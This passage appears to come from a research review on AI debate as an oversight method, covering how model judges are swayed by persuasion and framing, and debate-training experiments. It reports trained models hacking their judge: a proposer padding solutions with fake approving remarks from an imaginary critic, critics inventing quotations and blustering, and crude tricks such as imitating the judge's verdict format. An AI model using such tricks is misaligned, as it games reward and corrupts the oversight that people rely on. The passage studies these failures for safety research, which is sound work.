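Gemini 3 Pro's last two figures come from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the older model was no longer available.

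The first five judges look almost equally hard to persuade on average, but the last two columns separate them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini mostly kept to their own verdict on a case. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict about half the time when the order changed, and accepted almost any argument presented without an opposing one. When it was given arguments for both sides, their effects seem to have cancelled out. A developer who chose a judge by its persuadability score alone could therefore end up with the worst one.

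### What the legal cases can't show

These disputes measure how sensitive a judge is to advocacy, but they can't show that this sensitivity makes verdicts less accurate, because they have no agreed answers. A judge that sides with the better advocate 70% of the time may be responding to fluent writing, or rightly responding to a point that the other advocate missed. In an interview for Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle said a judge should be open to persuasion, since otherwise there would be no point in letting the parties argue, but should not be swayed by a skilled advocate.

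The order test is an exception. The order of the parties is legally irrelevant, so if a case has a right answer, a judge that gives opposite verdicts in the two orders must be wrong in one of them. The error rate on these trials is therefore at least half the share of reversed verdicts, which is about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29% for GPT-5-nano.

Suttle and Lillis also looked at whether content or delivery had moved the judges. They had two advocates argue against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so content seems to matter, though usually only a little.

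Other results suggest that the model judges also responded to something besides legal quality. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side, and both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges had. But neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates are a weak standard, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. All four Qwen judges also favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

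### Arguing for what one already favours

Moral questions have no answer key either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), who studied judges with false beliefs a year later, tested whether models argue better for positions they hold in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*. They asked four models for their opinions repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's opinion stayed the same. One was whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The models then debated each other in pairs, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

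All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own opinion. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, where a lie is a statement the speaker doesn't believe.

A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different debaters, side assignments and orders. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same position, compared with about 58% if the judge had chosen at random. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they didn't measure those beliefs. If the judge agreed with the debaters on most questions, a model arguing against its own opinion was usually arguing against the judge's opinion too.

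The quality ratings fit this explanation. GPT-5 compared the arguments that each debater had written for and against its own opinion, and more often preferred those against it for relevance, clarity and use of evidence. So the debaters won more often when arguing for their own opinions, even though GPT-5 tended to rate those arguments as worse. These results don't show whether debate favours true answers, because a model's opinion can be false.

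### Who speaks first

In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before writing and gets the last word. In the moral debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings.

The choice of sides may explain part of this advantage. The first speaker picked its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and often abandoned its own opinion to suit that judge. The description was false, because the real judge was told to stay objective. So the first speaker often defended a position that neither it nor, probably, the judge believed, while the second speaker got the easier side.

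Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern among people judging debates about detective stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, two for each speaking order, so one pair may have had easier mysteries.

Showing the judge identical arguments in both orders avoids these problems. When Suttle and Lillis did this, three of their 20 judges had a significant preference for the first party and five for the second. The small models that Carro and colleagues tested in 2026 favoured the first argument. Which position helps seems to vary by judge, so a researcher has to check each one. Showing every debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, works only if the debaters write simultaneously, because a reply makes little sense before the argument it answers.

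### How often a confident falsehood wins

With known answers, researchers can count the times persuasion leads a judge astray. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, call the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer the persuasion override rate. A second version gives more weight to confident verdicts:

confidence-weighted rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

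Suppose a judge gets one of four questions wrong, and its confidence is 0.9 in the wrong verdict and 0.3 in each of the others. Its plain error rate is 25%, but its weighted error rate is 0.9 / 1.8, or 50%. The weighted rate exceeds the plain one only when the judge is, on average, more confident in its mistakes than in its correct verdicts.

Agarwal and Khanna used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One copy of a model explained the true answer neutrally, a second defended a false answer forcefully, and a third judged between them without any rebuttals. They tested five small open models and varied the word limit for both sides from 30 to 300. Most of the models made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words. Beyond that, some got worse and others stayed fairly steady.

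The test covers only the column in the table of four judges where the wrong side alone has polish. The researchers never had both sides argue plainly or gave the true answer the forceful advocate. They also did not ask the judge for its answer beforehand, so some of the overrides may be misconceptions it already held. The override rate therefore measures how often a false answer won, whether or not its delivery was the reason.

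### The same challenge, worded differently

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) comes closer to separating delivery from content. Each of eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then received a conflicting answer from another model. The conflicting answer was right in about half the cases. The researchers varied its wording and how much reasoning it contained, and in one condition they asked the model to judge the two answers side by side.

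| Form of the challenge | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, for the model to judge | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 |
| Follow-up message with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21.1 |
| Formal follow-up with the answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17.1 |

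Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

Models accepted the formal answer-only message 24.1% of the time and "The answer should be C" 84.5% of the time, although both contain the same information and no reasons. The blunter wording hardly improved their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Adding full reasoning to a challenge raised the models' acceptance of it by about 35 points when the challenge was right and 29 points when it was wrong. Most of the persuasive effect therefore did not depend on whether the challenge was right.

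Judging the answers side by side gave the best results. It would have raised accuracy from about 50% to 62%. That gain is half the difference in the table because right and wrong challenges were about equally common. This is mildly encouraging, since side-by-side judging was the condition most like a debate. Unlike in a debate, though, one of the answers was the model's own, and neither side could reply to the other.

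Suttle and Lillis found a similar framing effect in their legal cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it reread the case with an opposing argument, and 55% of the time when the same kind of argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict slightly less often in response to a user's reply than on rereading the case.

### Changing delivery alone

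Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, isolated the effect of delivery by adding persuasive phrases to mathematics solutions that all contained an error. Fourteen models graded the solutions from 0 to 5. The most effective phrases were appeals to consistency, such as a claim that the judge had supported the same reasoning before. Persuasion raised the average score on a set of problems by up to 8%, and larger models were not clearly more resistant. Appeals to pity sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because they included an admission that the solution had limitations.

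These increases are small next to the graders' original mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave the flawed solutions on one benchmark an average of 3.48 before any persuasion and 3.59 after an appeal to consistency. Its failure to penalise the error properly mattered much more than added flattery or false authority. A debate opponent could point out the error, but the main test had no opponent.

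Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiment is the best model for a fuller test. They used detective stories with a known culprit and gave a rhetorical trick, such as jargon or a logical fallacy, sometimes to the side that was right and sometimes to the other. They could therefore measure whether a trick moved judges toward the side using it, regardless of the truth. Among their human judges, tricks did so by an average of 8.6 points.

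The study doesn't show how often such tricks sway model judges, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six screening models towards the side with the trick and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to expose the trick. The longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, so that manipulation changed the content as well as the delivery.

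A complete test would use unscreened debates and let the opponent respond to the trick. It would also remove a decisive piece of evidence from some versions, to check that the judge notices when the better argument is missing. This second part is needed because a judge could pass the first by ignoring the whole debate, not just the tricks.

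## Training debaters against a fixed judge

The advocates in these tests used tricks because researchers asked for them or wrote them in. In training, a model can find tricks that nobody has thought of. The model writes many answers, the judge scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training can magnify the effect of even a small flaw in the judge. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the judge overrates. If each round of training multiplies the odds of that phrase by 1.1, about half of all answers will contain it after 73 rounds. The phrase might not appear at all in a study of a few hundred untrained debates.

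### Self-play on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first clear success, after an attempt at Anthropic in 2023 had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and argued for two turns about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. They used the judge's final confidence, not the correct answers, to determine which speech had worked better, and trained the debater to produce more speeches like it.

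By the end of training, the debater won 67% of debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge, which stayed the same, was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Their success also carried over to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o, and their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned what convinced one particular model.

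It is less clear whether the debaters' criticism of each other helped. The researchers also showed the judge arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate sessions, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

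Hearing a case for each side therefore accounted for seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant. In preliminary work with one-speech debates, the same researchers' group, NYU's Alignment Research Group, had found no significant difference between debate and two consultants side by side (p = 0.38). Accuracy also rose with the advocates' skill at nearly the same rate in both setups. A rise in judge accuracy is therefore weak evidence for debate unless the judge in the comparison condition also hears both sides.

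The judge in this work was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts from earlier debates. Before that training, they could raise its error rate by ten points with crude tricks, such as beginning and ending a speech by restating the question with the wrong answer, or ending with a line that imitated the format of the judge's verdict. Neither trick worked on the trained judge. But the researchers already knew about these weaknesses, and the debaters may not have been able to find others because they were much smaller models than the judge.

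### A stronger model and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test in which the judge lacked skill rather than information. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

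In single-player training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short objection before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the votes set the rewards. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, its proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy directly on the true answers, which gives a rough estimate of the results a perfect judge could have produced. The other runs used the true answers only to measure progress.

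A developer would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. In a plain-language account, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

To detect judge hacking, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the verdicts and the truth. It combines the numbers of right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

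MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is correct and about 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The invented figures below show why the coefficient is more useful here than the proposer's reward. In both columns, 70 of 100 answers are right.

| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 65 | 70 |
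| Right answers rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 28 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.22 |

The proposer's reward rises by almost a third although its mathematics is no better. In single-player training, the reward likewise kept rising while the MCC fell, and the share of correct answers rose and then declined.

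### How the proposer fooled the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fill its solutions with remarks approving its own work, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

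In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The correct answer is 704. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, because letter 9 may already be typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon, and adding these up over all the subsets gives the total. The proposer noted that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might remain, but assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 2⁷, or 128. Its solution included an imaginary critic who "can't find flaws" and ended by repeating that it was confident. The judge retraced the same steps and accepted 128.

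With a critic present, the late-stage proposer no longer showed this behaviour, though it still took shortcuts. In one debate, it had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a necessary condition on the numbers and assumed the condition was also sufficient. The critic replied that at the proposed minimum the relevant equation has only one real solution, when it needs three. The judge correctly ruled against the proposer.

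Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

### What debate gained

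These were the highest accuracies on problems that the model had not trained on:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers. Accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers, so the gain from debate was only about two points. The 45% also depends on a single run with true answers, compared with three runs for the judge alone and four for debate. If that run's real accuracy were at the bottom of its 95% interval, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the chance that debate has a higher peak accuracy than the judge alone at 99.87%, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem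 as independent.

More importantly, accuracy with debate levelled off after its peak instead of falling, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they could easily continue single-player training past that point.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two players in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A single-player run at the same slower pace would show how much of the delay in hacking was due to the critic.

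Other changes to single-player training did not help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up hacking, although Kim and Khashabi had found that models without such training judged best this way. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### The critic that wrote too much

Debate training worked only when critiques had a length limit. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Longer critiques won because the judge preferred long arguments, a bias that Khan and colleagues had controlled for in their experiment. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

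They capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward for going over. All three limits prevented the collapse. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and could sometimes dominate, but the proposer's accuracy held. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, especially to judges who most need the explanation.

Some of the critic's difficulties seem to have come from the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic with the true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway.

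### A weaker judge needed another round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In single-player training, the model now learned to hack the judge very quickly. Debate with one critique was more resistant to hacking, and debate that also included a reply from the proposer was the most resistant. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no reply.

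The extra round made no difference with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that later speeches added nothing for judges who could already use the first critique. A reply seems to matter when the judge is too weak to evaluate a critique without it.

The arguments were poor. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations or accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than when the proposer could not reply.

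Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, though sometimes clumsily, writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training soon overrode the instruction, and in each format the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without it. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

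### A worse judge and a better proposer

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent project of similar design. In that project, the proposer became more accurate during debate training, but the judge became less accurate because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a version with more turns, the critic first called the solution correct, then denounced it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

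A proposer can learn from a judge who is getting worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluster, the judge accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, judge accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, but the proposer's average reward is still 30 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

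Judge accuracy, the usual measure in debate experiments, can therefore be a misleading guide to how well a judge trains debaters. A proposer may still learn well from a judge who is uniformly too harsh, even though that judge's verdicts are unreliable. It learns nothing from a judge who rejects everything, and the collapse in the runs without a word limit shows that a critic can make a judge do this.

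### Selecting arguments instead of training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper way to study the same pressures. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. That takes over 52,000 model calls per problem, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the group calculated what would happen if the proposer and the critic each picked the best of several attempts.

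If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solution the judge rates highest comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. This mild selection pressure was enough to expose flaws in the judge. Choosing the solutions it rated highest made the proposer less accurate on programming problems, but raised accuracy by about 20 points on grid puzzles.

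Adding a critic generally improved accuracy and reduced hacking on programming problems and formal proofs. A reply from the proposer helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on proofs. Choosing the strongest critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mostly because averaging over them gave a steadier score. But the main experiment had only 28 problems, and the method couldn't detect small benefits.

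On some problems a stronger critique clearly mattered. One program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error in that case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula was wrong, but the stronger critique's calculation was too, because the correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other.

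### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | The concurrent project | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, grid puzzles, formal proofs |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict |
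| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| Method | Training | Training | Selection |
| Effect of improving the critic | Real objections and quibbles | Spurious objections | None measurable |

Starting skill is a more likely cause of the difference between the two training experiments than who spoke last. Speaking order can't be the only cause, because in both experiments the critic could have the last word and earned its reward by getting solutions rejected. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other project's model could already solve most of its problems. When problems are easier, a critic gains more from learning to attack correct solutions, because fewer solutions contain real mistakes. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that attacks only real mistakes has something to attack in 5% of cases, compared with 30%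 if 70% are right.

The judge probably mattered too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic also started bluffing. A critic with several hundred words also has more room for rhetoric than one with 150. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

The studies also differ on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate against a fixed critic did no better than single-player training, whereas Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough. Selection may stop before the proposer learns to get past an ordinary critic. It also works on one problem at a time, so it can't produce a habit that fools the judge on every problem, as the proposer's imaginary judge did. Kenton and colleagues saw signs that such habits spread easily. Improvements in reward carried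 over to new problems better when the reward came from a judge than from true answers, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems.

Wu et al. (2026) found in *RLAC* that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones for writing factual text and code. In their method, an outside check decides whether the critic's objection is valid, so the critic can't win with an objection that is persuasive but wrong. This may be why training the critic helped.

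### Beyond mathematics and model judges

The evidence that debate training keeps debaters from hacking a less skilled judge comes from math problems with a single final answer. Progress on these problems is easy to measure. As in the early trials without training, though, exposing a bad step doesn't prove the answer wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem again. In an essay or a research plan, a bad step would itself count against the work, but a persuasive falsehood might also be harder to spot.

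One attempt outside mathematics failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a version of prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. The players settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what players can learn in training. But their players had only one billion parameters, and some couldn't reliably state a probability when asked, so the failure may have as much to do with the models as with the protocol.

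None of these experiments trained debaters against people. A person could hardly cast eight votes on every solution in a long training run, so a developer would probably use a model that imitates human verdicts, as the NYU group did. Debaters would then learn that model's weaknesses, which may differ from those of the people it imitates.

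## Persuasion research on who follows arguments and who follows cues

A model trained to imitate human verdicts will copy some of people's weaknesses as judges. Psychologists studied those weaknesses long before language models existed, usually by giving people one persuasive message and measuring how far their opinions moved. Around 1980, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a well-known account of the results, the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking an argument through.

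According to the model, people think an argument through when they have both the motivation and the ability. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion, and people who take it are persuaded by good arguments but not by bad ones. People who don't care about the issue, or can't follow the speaker, take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials, likability, or number of points made. Debate needs judges who take the central route, because a dishonest debater can often supply cues as easily as an honest one.

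### An exam next year or in ten years

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a recorded proposal that students be required to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

The researchers varied three things. They told half the students that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might come in ten years. Half believed the recording was based on a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, and half believed a local high school class had written the report. The arguments were either strong (for example, test scores had stopped falling at universities that introduced the exam) or weak (for example, a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job). Both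 versions had eight arguments and were equally long, and the same man read both.

The table gives average agreement with the proposal in standard deviations. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
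| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the prestigious source raised it by only about 0.1. Among students who would have left by then, the arguments raised agreement by about 0.3 and the source by about 0.7.

The uninvolved students remembered as many of the arguments as the involved students did, but they gave less weight to the quality of those arguments. A judge who can repeat both debaters' points therefore may not have weighed them.

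Each of the eight groups had only about 18 students, and the finding that the source mattered more to uninvolved students barely reached significance (p < 0.05). Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, where celebrity endorsers had more influence on people with little interest in the product. But a later dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, describes the results of studies on personal stakes as "somewhat unstable". Johnson and Eagly argue that this is partly because three research traditions have treated involvement differently. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, prefers a rival model in which a person's mental capacity is elastic.

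It can also be hard to tell an argument from a cue. Chaiken (1980) found that involved readers were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whereas uninvolved readers responded to how likable the author was. Petty and colleagues objected that anyone can notice that six arguments are more than two without thinking about them, so they kept the number of arguments constant. The same ambiguity has returned in experiments with AI, which can produce far more claims than a person can.

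In *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects*, people watched a conversation between two speakers, one more visually prominent than the other. Viewers with a stake in the issue responded to the arguments regardless of which speaker was more prominent, while the others gave more superficial ratings.

Judges in debate experiments have no personal stake in the questions they decide, such as whether a character in an old science fiction story wanted a scapegoat, so researchers motivate them with pay, bonuses or a leaderboard. None of the studies here tests whether these incentives make judges think as carefully as a personal stake would.

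### When people want to follow the argument and can't

Motivation doesn't help a judge who lacks the ability to evaluate the arguments. Petty and colleagues list distraction among the things that should push people towards cues. They reason that a distracted listener will miss both the flaws in a weak argument and the force of a strong one, so distraction could make a weak argument more persuasive and a strong one less so. Petty had published experiments on this with Gary Wells and Timothy Brock in 1976, in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*.

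Time pressure seems to have a similar effect. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a 1989 experiment by Mackie and Worth in which people under time pressure used shortcuts instead of evaluating the arguments. It also cites Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), who found that people evaluated the content of a simple message but judged a complex one by the apparent expertise of its source.

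Cooper and colleagues tested whether jurors do the same. They assumed that jurors are motivated to reach a fair verdict, so any reliance on cues would come from a lack of ability. They showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a trial in which a man claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company.

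The researchers varied only the biochemist's language and credentials. In the simple version, he said that PCBs caused liver disease in animals. In the complex version, he used terms such as "hepatomegaly" to convey the same information. Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the two versions had the same meaning. He had either degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and gave complex testimony.

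The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| The plaintiff's expert | Jurors | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, impressive credentials | 12 | 11 | 96% |
| Complex testimony, modest credentials | 16 | 10 | 49% |
| Simple testimony, impressive credentials | 14 | 9 | 53% |
| Simple testimony, modest credentials | 12 | 10 | 70% |

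Jurors found complex testimony far more convincing when the expert had impressive credentials than when he had modest ones. With simple testimony, they found the expert with impressive credentials slightly less convincing, though that difference could be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues speculate that a distinguished professor who speaks plainly disappoints people's expectations.

The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It reports p = 0.001 for the difference between the first two rows (11 out of 12 against 10 out of 16), but Fisher's exact test, the method it names, gives about 0.18. The jurors' probability estimates support the conclusion much better, because the effect of credentials on these estimates depended on complexity (p < 0.001). However, all of this evidence comes from 54 people and one invented case.

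The case also has no correct verdict, so the experiment can't show that credentials led anyone astray. If distinguished experts are right more often than obscure ones, a juror who can't follow the science does well to trust them. Debates between two copies of the same model remove this option because both sides have identical credentials. A judge who can't follow such a debate must rely on less informative cues, as some non-programmers in the New York University code pilots did when they looked for signs that an advocate was lying badly.

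### Prior belief and the quality of an argument

Even when judges are able and willing to think hard, more thought doesn't always bring them closer to the truth, because they can use it to defend what they already believe. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge report in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that people disputed opposing arguments about gun control and affirmative action but accepted supporting ones uncritically.

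Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) ran the classic experiment on 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study and replies to them.

Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduced the original results and repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Participants rated how convincing each study was and how far their own attitude towards capital punishment had moved, both on a scale from −8 to 8.

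| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in attitude | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing, in 1979 and again 35 years later. Both also reported that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original position. Many researchers concluded that balanced evidence drives people further apart, which would be a problem for debate because debate consists of balanced evidence.

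Guess and Coppock accept that the ratings were biased but reject this conclusion. The students reported their own change of mind, and later replications that measured attitudes before and after found no such divergence. The original study also had no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had read.

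Coppock describes the same pattern on other issues. Republicans and Democrats started far apart on a flat income tax, but an opinion article supporting it moved both groups towards it by similar amounts, between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale. Some people do become more extreme, though Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call this infrequent. Taber and Lodge found it mainly among people with the strongest opinions.

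A judge may therefore call the honest debater's case weak and still move towards that debater's answer. This is consistent with the COVID-19 debates, in which even the most confident judges corrected a third of their wrong answers.

In the 1979 experiment, students who had seen only the finding of each study moved towards that finding, whether they were supporters or opponents. Once they had also read the criticisms and replies, each group reported moving towards its own side, whichever study it was reading about. Because a debate includes criticism of both sides, it may give a prejudiced judge reasons to dismiss whatever is unwelcome. The evidence for this is thin, though. In the replication, both groups leaned towards their own side from the start.

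*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann compared how belief and argument quality influence people's ratings of arguments. People rated their beliefs on topics such as abortion and gun control, and rated good and bad arguments about them. In the first experiment, the effect of belief was about three times as large as the effect of quality. It made no difference whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

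Some of the bad arguments in the third experiment contained evidence on both sides. The left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants still preferred the version that matched their own political leaning.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap among 112 people in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*. On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Each step up the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, so ratings from people at opposite ends of the scale differed by 1.2 points.

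Whether prior belief or argument quality has the larger influence depends on the comparison. Two people who are two steps apart, one leaning slightly against a claim and the other slightly in favour, would differ by only 0.4, less than the effect of quality. Quality would also have looked more important if the bad arguments had been worse. The finding seems stable, but *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, lists only one successful replication, which comes from the same research group.

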